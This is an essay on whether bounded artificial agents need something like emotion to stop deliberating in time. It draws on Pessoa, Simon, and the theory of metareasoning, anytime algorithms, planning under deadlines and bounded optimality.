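# Emotion, Urgency and Bounded Computation: Whether Artificial Agents Need an Equivalent

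## The claim that emotion makes an agent act in time, and the terms it uses

Some psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers hold that emotion makes an agent act in time when it can't keep thinking. On this view, fear makes a person who smells smoke head for the stairs without first comparing every route out of the building. An agent here means anything that pursues goals by acting, whether a person, an animal, a robot or a program. An agent is bounded if its time, memory and computing power are too limited to work out the best action in every situation, as every known agent's are. If people need emotion because they are bounded, robots and programs may need an equivalent. The idea is old in AI. When Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman set out to design an artificial agent with many competing goals in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), they started from principles that Herbert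 Simon, one of the founders of AI, had published in 1967.

### A breakdown in the desert

In the Aeon essay *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel* (2018), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa imagines someone whose unreliable car breaks down in the desert at the hottest time of day. The driver needs a quick fix that gets the car to the next town rather than a perfect, permanent repair that might take many hours in the sun. Pessoa thinks that an android that did not feel the stress of the situation could spend too long looking for the best solution when a good one would do. He also imagines a crew of robots on Mars who run short of time and have to know which materials to collect first. On his account, emotion would help an agent both to stop deliberating and to prioritize correctly.

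The argument about urgency predates Pessoa. His 2017 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, excerpted at length in MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017), describes two decades of proposals for adding emotion components to autonomous agents, and lists the need to instil urgency as one of the standard reasons. The claim about urgency is independent of his broader thesis that emotion should pervade the whole architecture rather than sit in its own module, which Belkaïd and Pessoa (2023) restated in *Modeling Emotion to Enable Intelligent Behavior in Robots*.

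In *Getting Emotional*, a post on his philosophy blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins replies to Pessoa that he does not find the desert example convincing. He argues that a person can recognize calmly and rationally that the situation is urgent, and that panic may block the search for a solution or spoil the concentration needed to carry it out. He adds that he knows of no practical task in AI for which emotion has looked necessary.

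Both writers confuse the time it takes to carry out a repair with the time it takes to choose one. An unemotional planner can handle the first delay if somebody has told it that hours in the sun are bad. It compares a twenty-minute fix with a six-hour fix, counts the heat against the longer one, and picks the shorter. An android that chose the six-hour repair would have the goal of mending the car as well as possible when it should have the goal of getting to town alive, and a racing pulse is poorly suited to correcting a goal. The time spent choosing is a harder problem, because an android with the right goal could still stand beside the car comparing forty possible quick fixes until the heat killed it.

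Hankins's more general argument overreaches because it compares emotion with reasoning that has already reached its answer. He suggests that an emotion adds nothing when it agrees with reason and does harm when it disagrees, because reasoning a problem through is always the best way to solve it. But the driver in the desert can only do as much reasoning as time allows, and a crude push towards a decent answer may well work better than a careful method that has not finished. Only Hankins's first point stands, that noticing the shortage of time can itself be calm thinking that takes little computation.

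### The argument in four premises

Pessoa's essay does not set the reasoning out step by step. Filled in, it runs like this:

1. A bounded agent in a changing world must sometimes cut its thinking short or redirect it.
2. It cannot do this by full calculation.
3. In people, emotion does it.
4. Any mechanism that does it must share emotion's main features.

If all four hold, every bounded agent in a changing world needs something like emotion.

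Hardly anyone disputes that thinking must sometimes stop early. Beaudoin and Sloman list the reasons. A person cannot plan for a large set of motives and assess them all at once, and she cannot be in two places at a time. Her knowledge of the world is always incomplete, and events outside her control sometimes happen too fast for her to consider the alternatives. While she deliberates about one goal, she is not deliberating about another, and often she is not acting either. An agent could ignore all this if its world stayed the same while it thought, just as a chess player with no clock can take a week over a move.

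The premise about calculation rests on a regress. To decide whether another minute of thought is worth having, the agent must estimate what that minute would yield, and the estimate also takes time. Calculating the value of that estimate would require another calculation, and so on. At some point the agent has to act on a rule without stopping to justify it. That seems right, but it rules out only full calculation. The agent could still use partial calculation, rules of thumb, alarm clocks and fixed limits on the length of a search, none of which anyone would call an emotion. Beaudoin and Sloman say that agents will have to assess goals by rule of thumb when information is missing or time is short.

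The claim that people use emotion to act in time is empirical, and it might mean that emotion sometimes does this, that it usually does it well, or that nothing else in people can do it. Only the third reading gives the argument real force, and it is the hardest to defend. *Labels, Rationality, and the Chemistry of the Mind*, a commentary on the emotion theorist Agnes Moors, reports her suggestion that behaviour which looks emotional may be goal-directed, because a person has several goals and an act that harms one may serve another. People tend to assume that emotional behaviour is too fast and automatic to be goal-directed. The commentary agrees with Moors that anyone who accepts that appraisals can be fast and automatic has no reason to deny that goal-directed thinking can be too. If so, the speed of a reaction does not show that emotion produced it.

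In *L'irrationalité*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, the social theorist Jon Elster grants that quick, nearly automatic emotional reactions to danger can be effective. Natural selection may have given people reactions that often match what a rational agent would have chosen. Elster argues that this does not make the reactions rational, because rationality is a property of the process that produces an action, not of the action itself. He also expects the match to be imperfect, and suggests that it failed, for example, in the conduct of Western governments after 11 September 2001.

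Elster's distinction between an action and the process behind it also counts against the last premise. If two processes can produce the same act, the fact that emotion gets people out of burning buildings does not show that a robot needs emotion to get out. Extending the claim from people to all agents requires a separate argument, which the desert example does not provide. The premise also depends on how broadly "emotion" is defined. Suppose an emotion analogue is any mechanism in an artificial agent that performs the control functions people attribute to emotion, whether or not the agent feels anything. Then any agent that reliably stops thinking in time has one, even if the mechanism is a kitchen timer wired to a planner. This makes the premise true by definition but of no use to a designer. One reader of Hankins's post saw this problem and asked whether we would still consider a perfectly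 pertinent and measured version of motivation to be emotion. The premise is informative only if it specifies which features of emotion the mechanism must share.

### The parts of an emotion

Psychologists commonly divide an emotion into an appraisal, a change in the body, a feeling and a tendency to act. When the car stops, the driver realizes that the heat is dangerous and the next town is far away (appraisal). The driver's heart speeds up (bodily arousal). Being in that position feels unpleasant (feeling). The driver is suddenly inclined to deal with the engine now and to drop whatever came before (tendency to act).

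*Impulsive action*, a paper on emotional impulses and their control, describes how these parts can produce behaviour without a plan. The agent appraises an event as pleasant or unpleasant, beneficial or harmful. The appraisal produces a state of readiness to change the agent's relation to the event by approaching it, holding on to it or getting away from it. That readiness may then trigger an action that fits its aim. The action is impulsive if no deliberation or conscious goal precedes it, but it still has a purpose, which comes from the appraisal. This is the most useful piece of psychology for the claim about urgency because it shows how an event can lead to a fitting action without deliberation.

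An emotion analogue would need some version of the appraisal, because redirecting an agent sensibly requires an estimate of what is at stake and how soon. The estimate has to be quick, so it will sometimes be wrong. Beaudoin and Sloman use the term "insistence" for a rough measure of this kind, which determines whether a goal gets considered at all. The analogue would also need the tendency to act, meaning that the appraisal must be able to change what the agent is doing. Registering the danger would not help an android that carried on comparing repairs.

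Bodily arousal seems unnecessary for an artificial agent. In a person it readies the muscles and speeds the heart, and Hankins notes that some of this preparation never came under rational control, so people could not call on it without emotion. A robot's designer, however, can let the planner switch the motors to full power. Some human emotions also occur without arousal. George Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, objects that by making arousal part of the definition, Elster excludes envy, pity, pride and regret, which he had earlier counted as emotions. Some roboticists nevertheless treat the body as central to emotion. *Is It Necessary to Integrate Evo-Devo to the Analysis and Construction of Artificial Emotional Systems?* reports the view that an artificial agent has emotions in the strict sense only if a mechanism tied to its bodily states guides its actions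 and decisions and improves its performance. A robot that monitored its own battery might meet that test, and a chatbot presumably could not. But the test is only for having emotions, so it leaves open whether an agent without a body could perform the functions of emotion in time by other means.

Ending a search and starting an action are changes in control, and one can specify both without mentioning experience. This considerably weakens the dilemma in IAI's *A puzzle about emotional robots*, which is that there are reasons to think any autonomous agent must experience something like emotion, and reasons to think no robot ever could. In people, the feeling of dread may be part of what moves the driver's attention, but that would not show that only a feeling could move attention in this way.

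Ainslie makes a suggestion that helps the other side. An opportunity to close a million-dollar deal can give a professional investor a strong motive without anything we would call emotion, so strength of motive cannot be what distinguishes emotions. He thinks the distinguishing feature may be intrusiveness, meaning that an emotion interrupts what the person was doing and keeps coming back. If he is right, a mechanism that interrupts an agent's thinking because something cannot wait would share that feature. The last premise would then have some content, though much less than most people expect from the word "emotion".

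### Urgency, importance, time pressure and impatience

All of this depends on the word "urgency", which people use for at least four things. Here it means how the value of reaching a goal, or the chance of reaching it, falls as action is delayed. Beaudoin and Sloman divide it into two kinds. Terminal urgency is how much time remains before the agent can no longer reach the goal. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. A smaller number means a more urgent goal. Gradual urgency is how much the agent loses for each unit of delay while it can still reach the goal. Their example is a student who loses 5 points for every day an essay is late.

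Let V(t) be the value of reaching the goal at time t, which can be used to describe both terminal and gradual urgency. For the train, V is constant until five o'clock and then drops to zero. Terminal urgency at time t is D − t, where D is the time of the drop. For the essay, V(d) = V₀ − 5d, where d is the number of days late and V₀ is the mark for punctual work. The gradual urgency is the rate at which V falls, 5 points a day. An essay worth 70 points on time is worth nothing after fourteen days, so it has a terminal point as well. Urgency can also depend on a changing probability instead of a changing value. The longer a bicycle stands unlocked in the street, the more likely someone is to steal it, although, as Beaudoin and Sloman remark, nobody worries about its being more or less stolen.

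A goal's importance is how much it matters to reach it, regardless of how much time is left. Some goals matter in themselves and others only as means. A goal that matters only as a means can quickly lose its importance. If a car breaks down in the desert, mending it matters a great deal until a lorry driver stops and offers a lift.

An agent is under time pressure when the time a task requires approaches or exceeds the time available. Two travellers at a quarter to five face the same terminal urgency, but if one lives five minutes from the station and the other twenty-five, only the second is under time pressure. The time required includes time spent thinking, so a faster thinker may be under no pressure in a situation that overwhelms a slower one, even though the goal is equally urgent for both. The quick fix in the desert works because it reduces the time required, although the sun stays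 just as hot.

*Measuring Impatience in Intertemporal Choice* traces the economists' use of "impatience" to Irving Fisher, who meant by it a preference for having satisfaction earlier. Elster distinguishes this from urgency, his word for a tendency to act sooner rather than later. Ainslie points out that this is narrower than ordinary usage, which also includes extreme impatience. A traveller taking the five o'clock train is impatient if she wishes there were one at four. If she can't sit still at home and reaches the platform at half past three, she wants to act sooner, even though she will arrive no earlier. Psychologists have studied a mild form of this urgency called precrastination, which means starting or finishing early even when this takes extra effort. *The dark side of precrastination* describes experiments in which people walked along a path and had to carry one of two buckets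 to the end, one standing near the start and the other further on. Taking the near bucket meant picking it up sooner but carrying it further.

Elster uses "urgency" for a state of the agent, whereas Beaudoin and Sloman use it for a property of the goal and its circumstances. The philosopher Elliot Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, distinguishes objective urgency from a sense of urgency, which may track it well or badly. When a teacher postpones a test, studying for it immediately becomes less urgent, but the student's sense of urgency stays high until the news arrives. Elster also notes, in *Explaining social behavior*, that emotions tend to have a short half-life, so delay can be a remedy for rash action. Ainslie observes that people sometimes hurry to retaliate while they are still angry, in which case their deadline comes from the anger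 rather than the goal. This complicates the claim that emotion makes people act in time, because it may only make them act soon, whether or not the goal requires it.

Porter defines urgency differently from Beaudoin and Sloman. He argues that urgent considerations are those that forbid further deliberation and require the agent to commit. He describes a doctor whose patient is suffering progressive nerve damage. A confirming test would take a day, the drug needs four to ten days to work, and each day makes more of the damage irreversible. A doctor who orders the test for the sake of certainty may be indulging in one thought too many. This is persuasive as an account of how an agent ought to respond, but as a definition it would make it true by definition that anything urgent requires the agent to cut thinking short. That is part of what the argument about emotion has to establish, since the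 traveller with fifteen minutes and a five-minute walk still has some time to think.

Personality psychologists also use "urgency" for a trait, which a person can have without facing a deadline. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes it as the tendency to respond rashly in extreme emotional states. Whiteside and Lynam found the trait when they looked for common factors in existing measures of impulsivity.

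The first of three cases that test the definitions is a trivial task due in a minute, buying an unwanted pen before its discount ends. Its terminal urgency is extreme and its importance is close to zero. Porter would say the task only feels urgent, because he holds that an unimportant consideration cannot properly be urgent. But urgency and importance are better kept separate when describing how an agent allocates its attention, since a mechanism that responded only to deadlines would buy the pen. Gradual urgency reduces this risk, because the loss from delay can never exceed the value of the goal.

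A grave task due in ten years may need an early start, even though it looks like the reverse case, important but hardly urgent. Suppose an old dam will fail in ten years and a replacement takes nine and a half years to build. The terminal urgency is still ten years, if one counts to the deadline as Beaudoin and Sloman do with the train, but the engineers have only six months in which to start. They need the measure of time pressure to see this, because the deadline alone would mislead them. The situation is unlikely to frighten anyone, since there is no noise or heat and the six-month margin appears only by subtraction. An agent that relied on alarm to know when to begin might well begin too late.

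Beaudoin and Sloman use planting seeds as an example of urgency that rises and falls. In winter, V(t) increases with time, so waiting improves the result and the gradual urgency is negative. In spring, V(t) starts to fall, and each week of delay reduces the crop until it is too late to plant that year. A gardener who only wants the seeds to grow eventually can try again the next year. Elster's urgency is only a push towards acting sooner, so it would lead the gardener to plant in January, when waiting would give a better result.

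## How long to think when time has a cost

An agent that knows how urgent a goal is still has to decide how long to think. Statisticians and computer scientists have a theory of this decision that treats thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. Another minute of thought may improve the agent's choice, but it also delays action, and the agent should act once the harm from delay exceeds the likely improvement. The theory has no term for emotion, so we can use it to see how much of timely action can be explained without emotion.

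The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. An agent with type I rationality takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if finding that action took no time. Type II rationality, in the wording that Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For a chess program with one minute per move, the type II ideal is to run the analysis that leads to the best move among those that finish in time.

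The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied the idea to programs that reason with probabilities. His 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, notes that limited computing power can make a complete analysis impossible. He proposed that a program should use information about how fast its answers improve, and weigh the benefit of computing further against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) used this comparison in a high-stakes medical domain to control how much computation a program spent on a problem before it acted or turned to another one.

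### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the comparison a general form in 1991. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the time used. For a computation x, with a constant price of time,

VOC(x) = E[maxₐ U(a, bₓ)] − maxₐ U(a, b) − c·d(x)

Here a is any action open to the agent, b is what it believes now, and bₓ is what it will believe after running computation x. U(a, b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, and maxₐ gives the value for the best action. E averages over the results x might produce, since the agent does not know the result beforehand. The computation takes d(x) units of time, and each unit lowers utility by c.

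*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a prospecting robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1 because it saves effort. Site A has a one-in-eight chance of gold worth 5, site B an even chance of silver worth 3, and site C an even chance of copper worth 2. An empty hole is worth nothing. Given these beliefs, the best action is to dig at B, which has an expected value of 1.5.

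Suppose the robot can first run a perfectly reliable test for silver that takes 3 units of time. The test has a 50% chance of being positive, in which case the robot digs for the silver and gets 3. Otherwise it takes an option worth 1. The average is 2, which is 0.5 more than it would get without the test. If each unit of time reduces the payoff by c, the test's value is 0.5 − 3c, so the robot should run it only if c is less than 1/6. A test that could not change where the robot digs would have a negative value for any positive c, however much the robot learned from it.

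The example involves a physical test, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the same model covers computation, which also takes time and changes what the agent believes. An agent that follows the formula runs the most valuable computation available and acts when none has a positive value. This rule is short-sighted if the agent considers computations one at a time, because two may be worth running together when neither is worth running alone.

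### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

An agent that stops thinking early needs an answer ready when it stops, and many algorithms do not provide one. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to recognize objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Somebody behind a partition puts the objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot has much more time for some than for others. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A program that gave no answer until it finished would be useless whenever the objects came quickly.

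Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that return an answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with running time. It should also be possible to suspend and resume them with almost no overhead. An algorithm's performance profile is the curve that relates its running time to the quality of its answer.

When several objects are on the belt, the robot has to divide its thinking time among them. This is simple if every profile has diminishing returns, so that each extra second on an object helps less than the one before. The scheduler works backwards from the last event and gives each slice of time to the object where it would help most. Dean and Boddy prove that small enough slices bring the result arbitrarily close to the optimum. They ignore the time spent on scheduling itself, arguing that it is negligible when the robot expects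 only a few events.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner has an anytime algorithm whose plan is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) after t minutes. The plan is worth nothing at the start, 63 after ten minutes and 86 after twenty, and it never quite reaches 100. If each minute costs c, the net value of thinking for t minutes and then acting is

N(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − ct

At time t the plan is improving at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) per minute. The planner should stop when this rate falls to c, the cost per minute, which happens at t = 10 ln(10/c). If c = 2, it should stop after 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 minutes, when the plan is worth 80 and the time has cost 32.2. If c = 5, it should stop after 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 minutes. If c is 10 or more, the plan never improves faster than c, so the planner should act at once.

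| Price per minute | Best stopping time | Net value at best time | Net value after 16.1 minutes | Net value after 10.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.1 minutes | 47.8 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 minutes | 15.3 | −0.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | act at once | 0 | −80.9 | −40.0 |

An agent that still thinks for 16.1 minutes when c has risen to 5 gets a plan worth 80 but ends up at about −0.5, slightly worse than if it had no plan. This is the same mistake as comparing forty quick fixes beside a car in the desert. The planner could avoid it by knowing the current value of c, and nothing else about the planner has to change when c goes up.

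The formula also supports the premise that a bounded agent must sometimes cut its thinking short, but only when delay reduces the net value of the result. As c approaches zero, the best stopping time grows without limit. The 100 in the formula represents importance, measured as the value of the best possible plan. If that value is W instead, the best stopping time is 10 ln(W/10c), which doesn't change when W and c both double. The planner therefore needs the ratio of importance to urgency, and an agent that noticed only urgency would rush its most important decisions.

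A constant c describes gradual urgency, like that of the late essay. When the urgency is terminal, as with a train to catch, a planner could instead think until it had only enough time left to carry out the plan. But it would have to know both the kind and the degree of urgency it faced.

### Estimating the price also takes time

The example assumes that the planner already knows c. In practice it would have to find out, and each minute spent doing so would also cost c. Suppose the planner knows only that c is equally likely to be 2 or 5. If it does not investigate, its best policy is to think for 10.5 minutes every time, for an average net value of 28.3. If it knew c from the start, it would average 31.6. The difference is 3.3, and a minute costs 3.5 on average, so the planner should investigate only if doing so takes less than about 57 seconds, and otherwise keep to the 10.5-minute limit.

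If the planner tried to calculate how long to spend estimating c, it would start the regress behind the argument's second premise. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues trace this regress for a standard class of planning problems with uncertain outcomes. Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about and for how long. For this class, both the original problem and the metareasoning about it can be solved in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But the metareasoning takes appreciably more computation, and each further level takes more still, so they conclude that practical systems need approximations. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) rejects metareasoning as a formal definition of bounded rationality on similar grounds, because the computation it was meant to account for reappears one level up.

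The regress would matter little if each level were much easier than the one below. Conitzer and Sandholm show that metareasoning can be hard even when the agent has excellent information about its own thinking. In their example, a newspaper company has a night to improve the routes of its delivery fleets in three cities. It can predict exactly how much each hour of computing on each city will save. With five hours it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one fleet and two on another. With six hours it can save 4, by spending all six on the third fleet, which got none of the five hours. A rule that assigns one hour at a time can't find this plan, because the extra hour changes the whole allocation.

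The general version of the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A fast method does exist when the performance profiles show diminishing returns throughout, which is why the stopping-time example took one line of algebra. But Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often have a setup phase in which nothing improves, and that some start improving again when they switch to a new technique after the old one stops helping.

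They also prove that choosing which action to evaluate next is NP-hard, even when each evaluation is a single step and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Their strongest result is that when an agent has to find out what situation it is in, choosing which tests to run is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still. For example, a robot has come to a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and the wrong manoeuvre would destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears. The robot therefore can't choose its first test without knowing how long it has.

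These proofs solidly support the premise that a bounded agent cannot control its thinking by full calculation, but they cover only the worst cases and don't show how common those are. They also assume a fixed allowance of time. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open the case where time has a cost instead, as in the formula for the value of computation. They add that they don't intend an argument against metareasoning, and suggest looking for methods that are usually fast or approximately right.

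### When plans expire

*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) studies a case closer to everyday urgency. An agent has several unfinished plans for getting to the airport, and each becomes useless at a certain time, such as when the bus leaves. If two plans each need five more minutes of planning and both expire in six, the agent should work on only one, because dividing its time equally would leave both unfinished.

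Shperberg and colleagues model an agent with n unfinished plans and one processor. For each plan, the agent knows how likely planning is to finish after any given amount of work and how likely the deadline is to fall at any given moment. It learns the true deadline only when the plan is complete, because the last step may turn out to depend on something with a fixed time, such as a bus. All these quantities are independent. The aim is to maximize the chance that at least one plan is ready in time. The researchers prove that this is NP-hard even if the agent knows every deadline exactly. The problem becomes tractable if the deadlines are known and the returns on planning also diminish in a suitable sense, but planning rarely meets the second condition, since a planner usually can't produce a plan until it has done a certain amount of work.

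They therefore propose a greedy rule, which chooses only what to work on next. It gives the next slice of time to the plan with the highest score

Q(i) = α/E[Dᵢ] − log(1 − fᵢ(eᵢ))/eᵢ

E[Dᵢ] is the expected deadline of plan i, and fᵢ(t) is the chance that t units of work, starting now, will produce plan i in time to use it. The work period eᵢ is the one that most reduces the logarithm of the chance of failure per unit of time. The second term therefore measures how much a unit of work on the plan would help. The first term is a bonus for early deadlines, and α sets its size.

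Shperberg and colleagues ran each method 500 times per problem, using artificial problems and problems from a robot logistics competition. The greedy rule found a plan in time in 77% of runs on average, compared with 52% for always working on the most promising plan and 36% for taking turns. They could compute the optimal policy only for a few of the smallest problems. On one with two plans and uncertain deadlines, the optimal policy succeeded 68% of the time and took 147 seconds to compute and test, while the greedy rule succeeded 61% of the time and took 0.07 seconds.

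The rule worked best in these tests with α set to zero, which removes its separate bonus for urgency. Deadlines still affected the choice through fᵢ, which falls when the work would probably finish too late. In 2021 Shperberg and colleagues replaced the bonus with a better measure of urgency. According to *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023), the new rule defines a plan's urgency as how much a fixed delay would reduce its chance of success. This is close to Beaudoin and Sloman's gradual urgency, except that theirs measures lost value. A planner with the new rule recalculated the urgency of its options at each round of allocation, and outperformed other planners on problems with external deadlines.

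All this assumes that the agent finishes a plan before it acts. Elboher and colleagues drop that assumption, and their airport example shows how much this can matter. A traveller has thirty minutes to reach Terminal C. The train leaves in six minutes and takes twenty-two, with a one-in-five chance that it stops at the wrong terminal and the traveller then needs a ten-minute bus ride. A taxi takes two minutes to call and twenty to drive, and paying takes either one minute or ten, with equal probability. Finishing the train plan would take eight more minutes of thought, so the train would leave first. Finishing the taxi plan would take either four minutes or eight.

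If the traveller must complete a plan before moving, only the taxi is possible and her chance of success is 0.25. If she may start moving sooner, she can work on the taxi plan for four minutes and call the taxi if the plan works out. Otherwise, she boards the train and works out the rest on the way. Her chance of success rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. The improvement comes from acting before she knows whether the action is right, which people tend to associate with impulse, though here it results from a calculation.

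The calculation is intractable in general, and acting early carries a risk that further thinking does not, because it can rule out other plans. A traveller who has boarded the train can no longer take the taxi. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) built a planner that approximates the calculation. Their opening example is a self-driving car in the path of a reversing truck. The car should probably get out of the way now and plan its route later. The planner estimates the chance of success with and without starting a given action immediately. It starts the action only if doing so improves that chance by more than a set margin and it has already explored enough of what might follow.

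On the logistics problems, this planner solved many more cases than one that had to finish planning first, when the simulated computer was slow. The advantage shrank as the computer got faster, and Coles and colleagues think that a planner that waits could do better on a fast enough machine, because it never commits to a poor first step. They suggest that robots in space would benefit, since processors there are usually at least ten times slower than those on Earth. Pessoa's robots on Mars would be in this position, and a rule about when to start moving would help them. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extends the work to robots that must turn outline plans into movements and decide at each time step which outline to refine.

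### Learning how long to think

All these rules still require some arithmetic about each option. An agent can also learn from experience how long to think, and then apply what it has learned almost instantly. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes a method that learns to approximate the best choice of computations. The method relies on the fact that the value of further thinking lies between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to estimate.

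In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, which they call a gate, to set the planning time in five games where time passes while the player thinks. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the planner searches through possible futures for one to four frames while the game carries on, and a fast reflex network makes the moves in the meantime. In timed versions of Hex and Go, the board stays still but the player's clock runs down. One pass through the gate takes a tiny fraction of the time of a search, so in practice the agent avoids the regress of planning how long to plan, which could paralyse it.

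The gate did better than every fixed planning time in all five games. The largest gain was in Tetris, where it scored 45.6 against 27.6 for the best fixed time. It scored about 10% higher in Pac-Man (2370 against 2149) and about 11% higher in Snake. In Go, where the score is the expected share of points against opponents, it reached 0.59 against 0.51. In Hex it reached 0.58, against 0.46 for the best hand-designed rule. When Muppidi and colleagues gave it less time on the clock in the board games, the same gate shifted towards its shortest planning time without further training.

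Danger makes the gate plan for less time in Pac-Man but for longer in Tetris and Snake. In Pac-Man it reacts at once when a ghost is near and plans for longer when the ghosts are far away. In Tetris it reacts quickly on an almost empty board and plans longest when the pieces have piled up and the game is close to being lost. In Snake it plans more when the snake has few safe ways to go. The effect of danger depends on whether the next few frames matter more than the quality of the next move, so a mechanism that always made the agent hurry when in danger would play Tetris badly.

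*When to Plan* (2026) describes a similar choice between a trained reaction and a slower planner. Planning k steps ahead takes αk units of time, where α is the time needed to plan one step, and carrying them out takes another k. The reaction takes no time to compute but is reliable only in situations like those in its training. This puts thinking and acting on the same scale, as in the stopping-time example.

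Adaptive rules for how long to plan do not always improve on a fixed amount of planning. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) compared a rule that chose between four and eight planning updates with a policy of always using eight. Before the test, the researchers had required the rule either to solve at least two more goals in no more planning time, or to save a quarter of the planning time without solving fewer. The rule met neither condition, as both methods solved eight of twenty challenge problems and the adaptive rule took slightly longer, 95.8 seconds against 94.6. The test was small, and the rule chose the number of updates only once per episode. But the result is consistent with the 57-second calculation, in which knowing how long to think brings a limited gain that the effort of finding out can easily cancel.

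### Choosing the program in advance

If a fixed rule can beat a calculation, a definition of rationality for bounded agents should allow for fixed rules. Good's type II rationality does not easily allow for them, because it requires the best deliberation on each occasion, and finding that may be harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian instead propose bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run would do better in that environment. They contrast this with the older ideal of a program that eventually returns the right answer, which a chess program could meet even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

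This ends the regress because the stopping rule is chosen outside the agent. A designer, a training process or natural selection has already compared the alternatives, so the program does not have to justify its rule while the clock runs. For example, on a machine that needs two minutes to discover the penalty for delay, a program that simply applies the 10.5-minute limit beats one that investigates first. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department chooses its doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

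Someone or something must still find the bounded-optimal program, which can be difficult. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. For more complex systems, they offer a weaker, asymptotic version of bounded optimality. A program is also optimal only relative to an environment. For example, the 10.5-minute limit does well when the price is 2 or 5 but loses 40 when it is 10.

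Psychologists have applied the same idea to people in resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped develop. Researchers work out the best use of a limited mind, then check whether people's habits of thought come close to it. A shortcut that looks like a mistake may be a good policy given the effort it saves. Muppidi and colleagues cite work in this tradition which found that people plan more when the stakes are high, much as these models predict. The approach needs an independent measure of the effort thinking takes, because otherwise a modeller can make almost any habit look optimal by choosing a convenient value for that effort.

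Fear and anger may be the brain's bounded-optimal rules for stopping and starting, as a defender of emotion could argue from this approach. But that would be a fact about brains and the conditions in which they evolved, and a different machine in a different environment would have a different best program. The theory establishes that a bounded agent in a changing world needs some quick way to decide when to stop thinking. The methods in this literature include a time limit, a ratio of two estimates and a small network trained on video games. They all take little time and do well enough on average, and nothing in the proofs requires them to resemble emotion in any other respect.

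Most of them share the weakness of setting the thinking time before the thinking begins. Muppidi's gate commits the agent for at most four frames, less than half a second, so little can go wrong before it chooses again. A planner that has committed to 16.1 minutes of thinking is more exposed. If the price of time rises from 2 to 5 in the eighth minute, the planner should stop immediately, because the new price justifies only 6.9 minutes. It will stop only if it keeps checking the price, which uses some of the time it is trying to save, or if another process can interrupt it.

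## Emotion as an interruption of thought

Suppose each minute of thinking deducts 2 points from the value of the planner's plan, and after eight minutes the deduction rises to 5 points per minute. The plan is then worth 55.1 points before the 16 already deducted, so acting at once would leave the planner with 39.1. If it keeps thinking for the 16.1 minutes it originally intended, it will end up with 23.5. An interrupt, which is a signal that suspends the current process so that another can run, would therefore be worth more than 15 points at the eighth minute.

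Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, argued that much of what people call emotion is an interrupt mechanism at work. He was writing about people, not about what machines need. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected in 1963 that computer programs lacked three features of human thinking: its part in a person's growth and development, its close connection with feelings, and its tendency to serve several motives at once. Simon left growth and development to another paper and tried to show that a theory of the mind as an information processor could include feelings and multiple motives.

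### One processor and many goals

Simon assumes that the brain is basically a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, roughly the time of the simplest reflex, its processes affect about seven familiar items in memory. Anything more interesting takes longer. Memorizing a pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds, and not much else can happen during that time.

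He also assumes that a hierarchy of goals controls behaviour. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, a person walks a block, crosses an intersection, checks the number and repeats. Walking a block in turn consists of steps with the left and right foot. Every step serves the goal at the top, so a person controlled only by this hierarchy would keep walking towards the 1400 block even while a dog was biting their leg.

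Each part of the hierarchy needs a rule for when to end, and Simon describes four:

- Achievement: the search ends when it reaches its goal, such as a chess move that leads to checkmate.
- Satisficing: it ends when the result is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: it ends when it has used up a certain amount of time, perhaps with the best option so far.
- Discouragement: it ends when a set of methods has failed.

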